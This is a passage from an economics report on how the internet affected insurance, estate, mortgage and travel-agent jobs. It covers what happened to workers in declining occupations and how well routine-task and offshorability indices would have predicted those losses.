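*Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (Brown and Goolsbee, 2002) provides direct evidence of how the web affected insurance prices. It examines term life insurance, which pays a fixed sum if the customer dies within a set period. Policies for the same sum and period are close substitutes, so customers can choose largely on price. From the mid-1990s, websites let them compare quotes from many insurers.

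The two economists used records of individual policies from the 1990s. Premiums depend heavily on who is buying and how much cover they want, so they ran hedonic regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic of the buyer and the policy adds to the price. After adjusting for those differences, they tested whether premiums fell further in groups whose internet use had grown faster. The approach resembles the local comparison that found no effect for travel agencies, but it measures the price customers paid instead of the number of firms.

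Premiums did fall further in those groups. Brown and Goolsbee estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the share of a group using the internet cut the group's average premium by as much as 5 per cent.

The economists tested whether internet users were getting cheaper insurance for some other reason, such as becoming better customers in ways the records did not capture. Premiums did not fall as internet use rose for kinds of insurance that the comparison sites did not cover, or in the years before the sites opened. This makes it much more likely that the sites caused the lower premiums.

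They concluded that the internet had lowered term life prices across the whole market by 8 to 15 per cent and saved customers $115 million to $215 million a year. Chicago Booth's *Life Insurance in the Information Age* reports that the average yearly premium for each $1,000 of one-year renewable cover fell from $3.20 in 1993 to $2.50 in 1997. On a $250,000 policy, that is a drop from $800 to $625, or 22 per cent. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the internet accounts for roughly a third to two-thirds of the fall.

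As more people went online, prices for similar customers first spread further apart and then moved closer together, as one would expect if searching became easier for some customers before others. When only a few people compare quotes, some insurers cut their prices to win them, while others keep charging everyone else the old price. Once most customers compare, the expensive insurers lose too much business to keep their prices high.

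The study measured prices, not the number of agents. If premiums fell by 8 to 15 per cent, agents who earned a fixed percentage of the premium would have made 8 to 15 per cent less on each policy, unless the insurer raised their commission rate. Customers could look up quotes online, but they still bought their policies offline.

The number of insurance agents kept growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* lists 241,730 on payrolls, about half the number in 2025. Data USA's *Insurance sales agents*, which uses household data, shows a rise of 19 per cent between 2014 and 2024.

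Besides term life, most agents sell car, home, health or business insurance. Customers typically renew these policies every year or more often, and the agent commonly earns commission each time. The insurer pays that commission, as airlines once paid travel agents, but customers who buy without an agent don't usually get the same policy for less. Every state requires agents to hold a licence, and most states limit price competition between agents by forbidding them to give customers part of their commission.

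Independent agents could, however, have lost a large share of the market to direct selling even as the count grew, because the bureau's definition of insurance sales agents includes those who work for insurance companies. When a driver leaves a local agent and telephones GEICO, which sells directly to the public, the person who sells the policy is also an insurance sales agent. Travel was different, because a traveller who telephoned the airline instead of a travel agent dealt with a reservation agent, who belongs to a separate occupation.

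### Estate agents

Before the web, American house-hunters depended on estate agents to learn what was for sale. Agents in each area pooled their listings in a database called a multiple listing service and showed them to buyers. From the mid-1990s, sites such as Realtor.com put many of these listings online. Zillow, which opened in 2006, added estimated values for millions of homes.

Home buyers began searching for themselves online but kept using agents. In surveys by the National Association of Realtors, the main trade association, the share of buyers who found their home on the internet rose from 8 per cent in 2001 to about half by 2018. Over the same period, the share who bought through an agent rose from 69 to 87 per cent. The association has an interest in showing that buyers still use agents, but the number of agents grew, so a large fall in their use is unlikely.

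Agents had given up their monopoly on viewing the listings, but they still controlled how a home got into the database, because a seller generally needed a member broker to enter it. Zillow became a member in 2021 to get listings directly from the local databases.

Sellers also normally paid both agents. On a $400,000 house with a 6 per cent commission, the seller's agent received $24,000 and typically passed half to the buyer's agent. A buyer who found the house online and used no agent did not automatically save the $12,000, because the seller's agent could keep it. The trade association's rules required a seller's agent to offer some payment to the buyer's agent when listing a home, and agents could see how much each listing offered.

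A home is also the largest purchase most households make, and many owners go ten years or more between moves, so few get much practice. States require agents to hold a licence, but owners may sell their own homes without one, and a minority have always done so.

Home sellers in Missouri sued over the payment rules. In October 2023 a jury found that the association and several large brokerages had conspired to keep commissions high, and set damages at about $1.8 billion. The association settled in March 2024, agreeing to pay $418 million and to change two practices from August 2024. Agents may no longer advertise payment for the buyer's agent in the listing databases, though sellers can still offer it elsewhere. A buyer must also sign a written agreement stating the agent's pay before touring a home with that agent.

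Commissions barely changed in the first year. Redfin, an online estate agency that tracks commissions, put the average for a buyer's agent at about 2.4 per cent of the price both when the new rules began and a year later. Many sellers evidently kept paying as before.

It is too early to see the settlement's effect in the employment figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics based its May 2025 estimate on six rounds of survey responses, and only two of them, in November 2024 and May 2025, came after the rule change. Existing-home sales in 2024 were also the lowest in almost thirty years, so a fall in the number of agents around that time would not be evidence against the old commission system.

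The number of estate agents rises and falls with the housing market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* lists 172,030 payroll jobs for sales agents, excluding brokers, up from 118,780 in 2001. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* lists 158,340. Membership of the National Association of Realtors, which includes the self-employed, swung much more, from about 770,000 in 2000 to nearly 1.4 million in 2006, then down to about a million in 2012 and back to 1.4 million by 2019.

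Membership can rise without a matching rise in work, because many states require only a short course for a licence, and a member who sells one house a year counts the same as one who sells thirty. Still, there were far more agents in 2019 than in 2000, although buyers had learned over those two decades to search for homes themselves.

### Loan officers and mortgage brokers

Loan officers assess applications and advise borrowers. Their numbers followed the housing market so closely that any effect of the web is hard to see.

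| Survey date | Loan officers | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 203,530 | |
| May 2007 | 356,990 | +75% |
| May 2011 | 284,530 | −20% |
| May 2020 | 308,700 | +8% |
| May 2025 | 274,330 | −11% |

The 2007 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, and the next figure comes from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. Each figure pools three years of survey responses, so the real peak was probably higher.

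Software had already changed the loan officer's job before the boom. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant firms that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced programs that checked whether a loan met their standards. Lenders could then get an answer in minutes instead of days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Loan Counselors and Officers*, an outlook archived in 2004, projected only average job growth despite rising demand for loans, because technology was making approval simpler and faster. Approval did get faster, but falling interest rates and loose lending brought in so many borrowers that lenders hired anyway.

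The number of loan officers fell after 2007, too early for online lenders to have caused it. Andreas Fuster and colleagues estimated in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019) that lenders with a fully online application made only 2 per cent of US mortgages in 2010. Their share reached 8 per cent by 2016, and they processed applications about 20 per cent faster than other lenders. The number of loan officers rose over roughly the same years.

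The latest fall, of 11 per cent, is harder to explain. Mortgage rates rose from around 3 per cent in 2021 to around 7 per cent in 2023, which left few owners with a reason to refinance. That alone could account for the fall. But online applications also became much more common, and the employment figures don't show how much each change contributed.

The fairest long comparison is probably between 2000 and 2025, since high interest rates discouraged refinancing in both years. The number of loan officers grew 35 per cent over that period, leaving it about 12 per cent higher than if it had only kept pace with total payroll employment. This gain is much smaller than the figures for 2007 would suggest.

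Mortgage brokers are intermediaries who find borrowers, compare several lenders and arrange a loan from one of them, while a bank's loan officers sell the bank's own loans. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts "mortgage loan officers and agents" in one occupation, so when a broker closes his business and joins a bank's payroll, it can count the move as a new job.

Mortgage brokers did very well in the housing boom and badly afterwards, for reasons that had little to do with websites. Lenders often paid them more for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate, and borrowers did not always realise it. When borrowers defaulted, many lenders stopped buying loans from brokers or went out of business. A 2008 federal law required states to license brokers individually, and a Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2011 banned paying brokers based on a loan's interest rate.

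Comparison sites such as LendingTree, which opened to the public in 1998, passed borrowers' details to lenders. A lender still had to verify the borrower's income and the value of the house, and someone usually had to chase missing documents. Borrowers go through this process only a few times in their lives, for the largest debt most of them will ever take on.

### The clerks behind the brokers

The clerks who process the paperwork in these markets have done worse than the people who deal with customers. The 2019 and 2025 rounds of the employer survey allow a direct comparison.

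| Clerical occupation | 2019 | 2025 | Change | Change for the matching sales or lending job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokerage clerks | 47,990 | 35,940 | −25% | +12% (securities sales agents) |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 257,000 | 214,260 | −17% | +17% (insurance sales agents) |
| Loan interviewers and clerks | 208,530 | 164,790 | −21% | −11% (loan officers, from 2020) |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its estimation method between these two rounds, which may have affected the size of the falls. The falls also came late in the web era, when firms had many other kinds of software for handling documents. Higher interest rates explain some of the drop in loan clerks, since lenders had fewer mortgages to process. But Americans did not trade fewer shares or make far fewer insurance claims in 2025 than in 2019, so brokers and insurers were probably handling the same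 paperwork with fewer people.

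## Pay and careers of those who stayed and those who left

More than half of US travel agents' payroll jobs have disappeared since 2000, but the agents who remain earn about as much as a typical American employee. Their median pay was $50,160 in May 2025, 1.6 per cent less than the median for all US occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It is much harder to find out what happened to the agents who left. The best evidence comes from studies of other shrinking occupations in Sweden and the US.

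### What travel agents earn

In May 2025, the lowest-paid tenth of agents earned less than $34,610 and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $76,660. The median for agents was much lower than the $68,190 median for service sales representatives as a whole.

These figures include commission but leave out the self-employed, so they miss the home-based contractors whose income depends entirely on what they sell. The annual figure is the hourly wage, $24.11 in 2025, multiplied by the hours in a full-time year, so the many agents who work part-time take home less. Employers report pay in bands instead of exact amounts, as the appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* explains, so a gap of one or two per cent between two medians means little.

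### Why average pay can rise while jobs disappear

Suppose five agents earn $20,000, $24,000, $28,000, $32,000 and $36,000, an average of $28,000. If the two lowest earners leave, the average rises to $32,000 even though nobody's pay has gone up, an effect economists call selection.

Pay can also rise because the remaining work is harder. If customers book simple flights themselves and bring only complicated trips to an agent, agencies need staff with more expertise and may have to pay them more. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) centers its account of AI and work on the value of expertise. Employers may also raise pay because young people think the occupation has no future and won't join it for the old wage.

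A median wage cannot separate these explanations, so researchers need to follow the same people over time. If agents who stay get unusually large pay rises, selection cannot be the only explanation. Data on age also help, because if newcomers avoid an occupation, its workforce should grow older, and the people who do join should be older than past recruits were.

Travel agents' median pay in 2025 is compatible with all three explanations. Agents who stayed moved towards cruises and specialist travel, which fits the explanation that the work became harder. But the bureau lists a high school diploma as the typical entry requirement and says on-the-job training typically lasts at least a month, so the median agent's skills probably did not change dramatically.

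### Obsolescence rents

*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) argues that fear of a technology can raise pay before the technology arrives, because workers need extra pay, called an obsolescence rent, to enter an occupation that may soon collapse.

Imagine a career in two equal halves. A safe job pays $40,000 a year throughout. In the threatened job, there is an even chance that pay will drop to $20,000 in the second half, and a worker who joins now cannot switch later. To match the safe job on average, the threatened job must pay about $46,700 while it lasts:

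46,700 + ½ × 46,700 + ½ × 20,000 ≈ 80,000

The additional $6,700 is the rent. An older worker who will retire after the first half gets the full $46,700 and bears none of the risk, so the job is a good deal for her. Some employers make do with fewer staff rather than pay the higher wage. Pay therefore rises while employment falls and the workforce ages.

In the economists' model, a young worker joins if

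(*w*ₜ − *ϑ*) + *δ*(E[*w*ₜ₊₁] − *ϑ*) > 0

where *w*ₜ is today's wage, E[*w*ₜ₊₁] is the wage she expects in the second half of her career, *ϑ* is how much she dislikes the work, and *δ* is the weight she gives to the future. The model measures pay relative to her best alternative, which counts as zero. When the expected future wage falls, today's wage must rise to attract the same person. Once the technology arrives, demand drops and so does pay, which at first falls below its eventual long-run level because too many people are still in the occupation.

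Their main historical case is teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. By about 1910, Americans could foresee the spread of motor trucks, although only about 10,000 were registered. Trucks did not displace many wagons until after the First World War. The number of teamsters fell from about 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920, then halved by 1930.

Using union pay scales from five cities, Cavounidis and colleagues found that teamsters' pay rose by 8.1 per cent relative to similar trades between 1913–16 and 1919, though the rise was only marginally statistically significant. Their pay then fell by about 20 per cent in a single year. The timing fits both the theory and a wartime boom in haulage. The economists answer that railway freight was roughly flat over those years, but this is only indirect evidence about local wagon deliveries.

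The evidence on age is stronger. The economists linked individuals across censuses and compared the 1910s with the previous decade. Men aged 30 at the end of the 1910s were about two-thirds as likely to have become teamsters as 30-year-olds had been a decade earlier, while the oldest men were more likely to become teamsters than before. Selection among existing teamsters could not produce that pattern, and it is hard to explain why older men would take up heavy work with horses unless the pay was attractive. MacLellan (2024), in *The unexpected sign that AI may soon take your job*, reports that the researchers saw a similar shift in age among dressmakers before garment factories took over, though the economists' 2024 paper uses only teamsters as historical evidence.

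For recent decades, the economists used Frey and Osborne's computerisation probabilities to identify threatened occupations. They focused on 152 occupations that had grown between 2005 and 2013 and had not shrunk sharply since, because the feared technology had probably not yet affected them. Between 2005 and 2019, weekly earnings grew about 0.32 percentage points a year faster in occupations with a 100% probability of computerisation than in those with a 0% probability.

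Adjusting for workers' age, education and other characteristics removed more than half of that difference, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Changes in who worked in these occupations therefore matter a good deal. But for 2013 to 2019 alone, the effect was larger, at about 0.9 points a year, and the same adjustment barely changed it. Over the full period, people who stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next also got slightly bigger pay rises if that occupation was threatened, which a change in who works there cannot explain.

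The theory predicts that pay is highest just before workers are displaced, which for travel agents means the late 1990s, so their pay in 2025 cannot test it. A fair test would compare agents' pay in the late 1990s with that of similar workers, and check whether the average age of new agents was rising. The theory also depends on people having time to react. Cavounidis told MacLellan that there would be no rent if AI took jobs very quickly.

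### Swedish workers in declining occupations

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022), Edin, Evans and colleagues followed people for 28 years, whether or not they stayed in their original occupation. Their results therefore include people who left, whereas an occupation's median pay covers only those still in it.

The study compared two editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook to find occupations, such as typist, telephone operator and welder, in which US employment had fallen by more than a quarter between 1984 and 2016. It then matched these to Swedish census records for about 877,000 people who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985. Because decline was measured with US figures, Swedish workers' own pay could not influence which occupations counted as declining.

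People in occupations that later declined already differed from others, for instance in having less schooling, so the economists compared people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. Using test scores from military service, they found that after these adjustments men in declining occupations had been about as able as other men. A stricter comparison also matched people by broad occupation and industry, and allowed for the job growth that forecasters had expected in 1985.

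| Outcome, 1986–2013 | Similar people | Similar people in similar occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings | about −5% | about −2% |
| Time in work | about 6 months less | about 2 months less |
| Chance of still being in the 1985 occupation in 2013 | 11 points lower | 4.5 points lower |

These losses are small, considering that employment in the declining occupations grew roughly 20 to 30 per cent less than elsewhere. They are probably overestimates, since the comparison group may have gained from the same technology. Only 29 per cent of the whole sample were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013, so many workers in declining occupations would have left anyway. Edin and colleagues found no sign that those who stayed in a declining occupation earned significantly less than those who left.

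Workers whose pay in 1985 was in the bottom third for their occupation did much worse than average, losing 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings and more than a year of work. If people could switch jobs freely, we would expect the best-paid workers to lose more. The best typist might be only an average cashier, while the worst typist would have little to lose by switching. The economists explain the result by arguing that weak typists also take longer to find any new job. Across the whole sample, about a third of the lost working time was registered unemployment, and nearly a tenth was retraining.

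People at the bottom of the pay range were also more likely than those in the middle to leave a declining occupation. People at the top were more likely to leave too, though this is less certain. Departures from the bottom raise an occupation's average pay and departures from the top lower it, so selection does not necessarily make those who stayed look better paid.

Sweden spends heavily on retraining and has strong unions, which may have kept the losses down. But an earlier version of the study found similarly modest average losses in the US, though the estimates were less precise. The speed of decline is a more serious reason for caution. Under the stricter comparison, no losses appeared for the first five to ten years, whereas US travel agents lost 29 per cent of their payroll jobs in about four years. Travel agencies were still adding staff in the early 1990s, so an agent who joined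 then had little warning.

### People who lost their jobs

Losses are larger for people who are laid off. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a study by Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, who used surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans through their careers. They counted a worker as displaced by technology if she lost a job in one of the occupations where technology cut employment most in that decade. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of people displaced from other occupations.

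The second comparison is more useful for judging technology, because losing a job hurts workers whatever the cause. It suggests that about half the damage came from being laid off at all and half from being laid off from a shrinking occupation. Workers laid off from shrinking occupations tended to move into more routine jobs that used their skills less. They also took about a month longer to find work than people laid off from more stable occupations, and recessions widened the gap by about three weeks.

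The Goldman and Swedish results are compatible, because some people can have serious losses even when the average loss is modest. If a quarter of the people in an occupation lose their jobs and 10 per cent of their earnings, and everyone else loses nothing, the average loss is 2.5 per cent. This is only an illustration, since the studies measure earnings differently.

Mei and Rindels found that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other technology-displaced workers, because they changed occupation more readily. People who took vocational or technical courses within three years of losing a job also had about 2 points more wage growth over the decade. Some of that difference may reflect who chooses to retrain.

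Workers who leave a shrinking occupation do not always move to a growing one. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues studied Americans in occupations with high AI exposure between 2018 and 2024. They report that, for workers who left declining occupations, the odds of entering another declining occupation were 5.2 times the odds of entering a growing one, after adjusting for the size of the destination occupations. The gap in the unadjusted shares is smaller, with 38 per cent of these movers going to another declining occupation and about 28 per cent to a growing one.

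A typical worker with a high school education who changed occupation had a 43 per cent chance of moving to one with median pay at least 5 per cent higher if the new occupation was growing, and a 30 per cent chance if it was declining. Song and colleagues compared the median pay of the old and new occupations, not each person's own pay, so some people who appear to have moved down may have earned more.

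Workers who keep their jobs can lose future promotions. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, used more than 18 million CVs to estimate what people in each occupation could expect to earn over their working lives. One additional industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered these expected earnings by about 1.5 per cent in the local area, and about a third of the loss came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations. People with 6 to 20 years' experience lost the most. Robots mainly affect manufacturing areas, so the effect may not be the same size for travel agencies. But thousands of agencies closed after 1997, so agents who kept their jobs had fewer offices they might one day manage.

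### How the travel agents left

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects almost no growth in travel agent jobs until 2035, but about 5,900 openings a year. Nearly all of those openings will come from people leaving the occupation, so roughly one agent in ten leaves each year in normal times.

This gives a rough test of how much of the decline agencies could have achieved without layoffs, by leaving vacancies unfilled. Payroll jobs fell by about 8 per cent a year between 2000 and late 2004, and again between 2008 and 2011. If agents had left at today's rate, agencies could have produced either fall by replacing only about one leaver in six. But fewer people quit during recessions, when other jobs are scarce, and an agency that closes an office can't wait for its staff to retire. Total hours worked at agencies also fell by 13 per cent in 2002 alone, more than normal departures could explain,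 so layoffs must have been a substantial part of that year's adjustment. In the late 1990s, agencies had probably adjusted mostly by hiring less.

The pandemic years are harder to interpret. According to FRED, 44,000 women worked full-time as travel agents in 2019, 23,000 in both 2020 and 2021, and 48,000 in 2025. The series is noisy, but the recovery was too quick for permanent retirement to have been the main response. It suggests that many women were temporarily out of work or on short hours, or that agencies found replacements easily.

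There is little direct evidence of where former travel agents went. The household survey records the job people held longest in the previous year, which Song and colleagues used to track moves between occupations. But it includes so few travel agents that a single year would show only a handful leaving. Agents who left an agency's payroll to sell cruises from home would not be among them, because they stayed in the occupation.

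The bureau's list of similar occupations at least shows what the obvious alternative jobs pay. In 2025 the median secretary or administrative assistant earned 4 per cent less than the median travel agent, and the median information clerk earned 9 per cent less. The median event planner earned 22 per cent more, but event planners typically need a bachelor's degree.

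## Measures of routine and offshorable work, checked against the web era

Long before anyone scored jobs for exposure to AI, economists had two measures of which office jobs were at risk. One was how much of a job consists of following rules, and the other was how easily someone in another country could do it. Either would probably have correctly ranked airline reservation agents as more vulnerable than insurance agents or estate agents, but neither does as well on travel agents.

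### The task approach

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, reasoned that computers carry out instructions programmers have written in advance, so they can replace workers only in tasks that follow explicit rules. Economists call these tasks routine, even when they take some training, as working out a fare with two stopovers does. Nobody can write complete rules for calming a nervous client or fixing a honeymoon that has gone wrong, so the three economists expected computers to help workers with such tasks rather than replace them.

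As computers get cheaper, employers buy more of them and pay for fewer hours of routine work. Non-routine tasks become more valuable, because an adviser who can find a fare in seconds has time for more clients. An occupation made up mostly of routine tasks should therefore shrink relative to one that relies mostly on judgement.

To test this, the economists needed ratings of the tasks in every occupation. They took them from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue in which analysts had rated more than 12,000 jobs. *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content...* (Mihaylov and Tijdens, 2019) describes the five ratings the economists chose.

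| Kind of task | Rating that stands in for it |
|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematics the job requires |
| Non-routine interactive | Responsibility for directing, controlling and planning |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity |
| Non-routine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot |

In 2013 Autor and another economist, David Dorn, reduced the five ratings to three scores. They averaged the first two into an "abstract" score and the next two into a "routine" score, and kept the last as a "manual" score. They then defined routine task intensity as

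RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This equals the logarithm of the routine score divided by the product of the other two, so an occupation's RTI is high when its routine score is large compared with both. The scores below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Routine | Manual | Abstract | Routine ÷ (manual × abstract) | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
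| Travel agent | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.0 | 1.61 |
| Stockbroker | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The manual score is somewhat suspect here because desk jobs need almost no coordination of eye, hand and foot, and a logarithm magnifies differences between very small numbers. If the stockbroker's manual score were 0.25 instead of 0.5, his RTI would rise from −0.22 to 0.47, and his job would look routine because of a rating that has nothing to do with selling shares.

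### How the test occupations rank on routine work

According to Dorn's *Data Access Policy*, a web page that distributes the scores, they come from the 1977 edition of the Dictionary. The people who rated ticket clerks for that edition couldn't have known about online booking sites such as Expedia, so this is the fairest back-test of any method.

The scores attach to census occupation codes, which are much coarser than the Dictionary. The World Bank publishes a list of codes based on the 1990 census. It has separate codes for insurance sales, real estate sales, financial services sales, and ticket and reservation agents, but none for travel agents. The census probably counted them with the ticket and reservation agents. If so, two of the six test occupations share one score, and the index can't show which was in more danger. Loan officers are probably counted in a wider category of financial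 specialists.

The group averages are still informative. Autor and Dorn grouped clerks, including ticket agents, with shop assistants, and this group had a high average RTI. They grouped financial sales jobs with managers and professionals, whose average was low. If each test occupation is typical of its group, the index correctly ranks the two losers above the four survivors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two losers share one score, and a random ordering would put that score above the other four one time in five.

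More recent ratings also show that reservation agents' work is highly repetitive. O*NET, which replaced the Dictionary, rates how important repeating the same tasks is in each job. Singulariki's *importance of repeating same tasks*, an unofficial page that restates the ratings, lists reservation and ticket agents first of 894 occupations, at 4.92 out of 5. These ratings postdate the web, so they can't count as a forecast. Emergency dispatchers come second, at 4.87, but callers still rely on them to send ambulances, so a job can be extremely repetitive without the customer being able to take it over.

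The index predicts timing poorly. Travel agencies kept growing until the mid-1990s, so anyone who took a high score from 1977 as a warning to stay out of the trade would have been wrong for nearly twenty years.

The approach is better at separating clerks from sellers within the same market. Processing a share trade or an insurance claim mostly means applying rules, and the clerks who do it have lost jobs while brokers and insurance agents have not.

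### Why selling fits the index badly

The two routine ratings, working to set tolerances and finger dexterity, suit factories and typing pools. The first describes a machinist's work, and the second describes an assembler's or a typist's. An estate agent would score low on both, but home buyers kept using agents for other reasons.

The ratings for non-routine work have a similar fault. Responsibility for directing and planning an activity describes a manager's work better than a salesman's. The Dictionary also recorded whether a job involved influencing people's opinions, which is close to a definition of selling, but the index leaves this out. A broker may therefore get a low RTI for handling figures rather than for earning the trust that keeps his clients.

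Researchers who use O*NET can choose ratings that fit sales better. Mihaylov and Tijdens describe a version of the routine measure by Daron Acemoglu and Autor that combines 16 O*NET ratings, including the importance of building personal relationships, which counts as non-routine. But Mihaylov and Tijdens found that O*NET offers so many ratings that there are nearly as many versions of the measure as there are papers. This is a serious problem for a back-test, because somebody who tries enough versions on travel agents will eventually find one that fits what happened to them.

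They judged each of the 3,264 tasks in the international list of occupations separately. They found that 16 per cent of 427 occupations consisted of at least 70 per cent routine tasks, and that these occupations held about 11 per cent of Dutch jobs. This method is more thorough than Autor and Dorn's. However, they classed a task as routine if computer technology could replace it, and by 2019 it was well known that people could book flights online. The method therefore lacks the main advantage of the 1977 ratings, which were made before the web existed.

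### Blinder's offshorability index

In the 2000s many economists worried less about computers than about the cheaper workers in India and China whom computers could now connect to American offices. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder 2007) scored occupations from 0 to 100 by how easily employers could move the work abroad. Blinder thought what mattered was whether a worker could deliver a service over a long distance without much loss of quality. This is different from whether the work is routine, since a statistician's work takes judgement but can easily be done remotely, unlike child care.

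Blinder sorted jobs with up to three questions. He first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If so, the job scored 25 or less. If not, he asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues. A job that could be done alone from anywhere, such as data entry, scored 76 or more. For the remaining jobs, he asked whether the whole team had to be in the United States. If it did, the job scored 26 to 50. If the team could move abroad, as in most factory work, the job scored 51 to 75. Blinder and his research assistant chose the exact scores by reading O*NET's job descriptions.

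Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of US jobs in 2004 were, or would become within a decade or two, potentially offshorable, and he favoured the upper half of that range. The top of the range was 37.8 million jobs. He said that only a fraction of these would actually move offshore. His scores only rank occupations, so an occupation with a score of 80 is not twice as offshorable as one with a score of 40.

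| Test occupation | Blinder's score | Change in jobs since about 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation and ticket agents | 94 | −31% (household survey) |
| Securities sales agents | 51 | +82% |
| Travel agents | 50 | −56% |
| Real estate agents and brokers | 25 or less | +52% (employees) |
| Insurance sales agents | 25 or less | +78% |
| Loan officers | 25 or less | +35% |

Pairing each of the two losers with each of the four survivors gives eight pairs, and the loser has the higher score in seven. The exception is the pair of travel agents and securities sales agents. A random ordering would do at least this well two times in fifteen, so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

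The mistake is large, though. Travel agents and securities sales agents have scores one point apart, on either side of Blinder's line between offshorable and non-offshorable work. Blinder's appendix lists 88,590 travel agents and 251,710 securities sales agents. By 2025 the number of travel agents had fallen 38 per cent, and the number of securities sales agents had almost doubled, though a change in definition probably accounts for some of that growth. The scores don't match the clerks' job losses either. Insurance claims and policy clerks, with a score of 93, lost 10 per cent of their jobs over the same period, while brokerage clerks, with a score of 67, lost 49 per cent.

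Blinder also had some hindsight, because he used O*NET data from June 2006, when online booking was already common and travel agents had lost nearly a third of their payroll jobs. A stricter test would start in 2007, which changes the list of occupations that lost jobs. Payroll jobs for loan officers fell 23 per cent between 2007 and 2025, even though Blinder considered their work practically impossible to offshore. The housing crash explains much of that fall, but the index would have given a forecaster in 2007 no warning of it.

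American travellers mostly booked for themselves rather than switching to agents in Bangalore, so offshoring is probably not the reason where the index ranks the losers correctly. A job that a worker can do at a distance is often one that a customer can do on a website, since neither requires anyone to meet. The score for reservation agents reflected the fact that their work didn't require meeting customers.

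### How far the scores depend on who gives them

Blinder tried to replace his own judgement of offshorability with a formula. The formula used five O*NET ratings related to personal contact, such as how important working directly with the public is to a job, and scored jobs with higher ratings as less offshorable. Among the 259 occupations he could compare, the rank correlation between the formula's scores and his own was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

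One of the largest disagreements was over reservation agents, whom Blinder ranked 14th most offshorable and the formula ranked 256th. They deal with the public all day, but often by telephone, and the ratings don't distinguish a telephone call from a meeting. A forecaster who trusted the formula would have considered them among the safest workers in the group.

Blinder also paid a human resources professional to score the occupations independently. Among the jobs both considered at least conceivably offshorable, their rankings had a correlation of 0.38. They agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73 per cent. Blinder reports a kappa of 0.79 for this comparison, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The counts in his table give only 0.44.

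Blinder and the economist Alan Krueger later used a household survey in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, drawing on both workers' own answers and the judgement of professional coders. By every measure, about 25 per cent of US jobs were offshorable, and their three preferred measures agreed with one another 70 to 80 per cent of the time. So the national total is fairly stable even when the measures disagree about particular jobs. They also found that routine work was no more offshorable than other work.

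More recent research avoids subjective ratings. The economist Agostina Brinatti and colleagues measured which remote jobs are easiest to offshore by how often employers and workers in different countries sign contracts for them. This is better evidence about offshoring, but it requires a market where such contracts already exist, so a forecaster in 1995 could not have used it.

### Ozimek's check

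Twelve years after Blinder published his scores, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, tested whether employment had grown more slowly over the previous decade in the occupations Blinder scored as more offshorable. He matched 414 occupations to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found no statistically significant relationship, whether he gave large occupations more weight, counted all occupations equally, or left out the ones Blinder had considered impossible to move.

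Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a New York Times account of the results. Of the 26 "highly offshorable" occupations that Ozimek could follow, 15 gained jobs and 11 lost them. Together the 26 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs, while the next most offshorable category gained more than 1.5 million. The number of data-entry workers, whom Blinder gave the maximum score of 100, fell, but the number of actuaries, who scored 96, kept growing.

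Blinder's scores did predict which occupations would have more people working from home. In 2017 the share was higher in the more offshorable occupations, and it had also risen fastest there. Ozimek concluded that Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do at a distance, but had been wrong to expect it to move abroad. Many travel agents also left high-street offices to sell from home.

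Ozimek wrote the study for Upwork, a website where companies hire remote freelancers, so his employer had an interest in its optimistic conclusion. But the main comparison uses Census data and Blinder's published scores, so other researchers can repeat it. A better objection is that Blinder was looking ahead "a decade or two" and never forecast how many jobs would move offshore. Ozimek's result is consistent with the claim that employers could move these jobs, but it shows that a high score was a poor reason to expect an occupation to shrink in the next ten years.

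An occupation can also stay the same size while some of its workers lose jobs or pay, if it hires as many people as it loses. *Do multinational firms export jobs?* (Oldenski, 2019) found that most US firms that increased their offshoring also hired more workers at home. But less educated workers and those who did routine tasks were more likely to lose jobs and pay. IZA World of Labor's *Offshoring and the migration of jobs* likewise reports that offshoring has little net effect on domestic employment and that workers move towards more complex jobs.

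### Broad groups and single occupations

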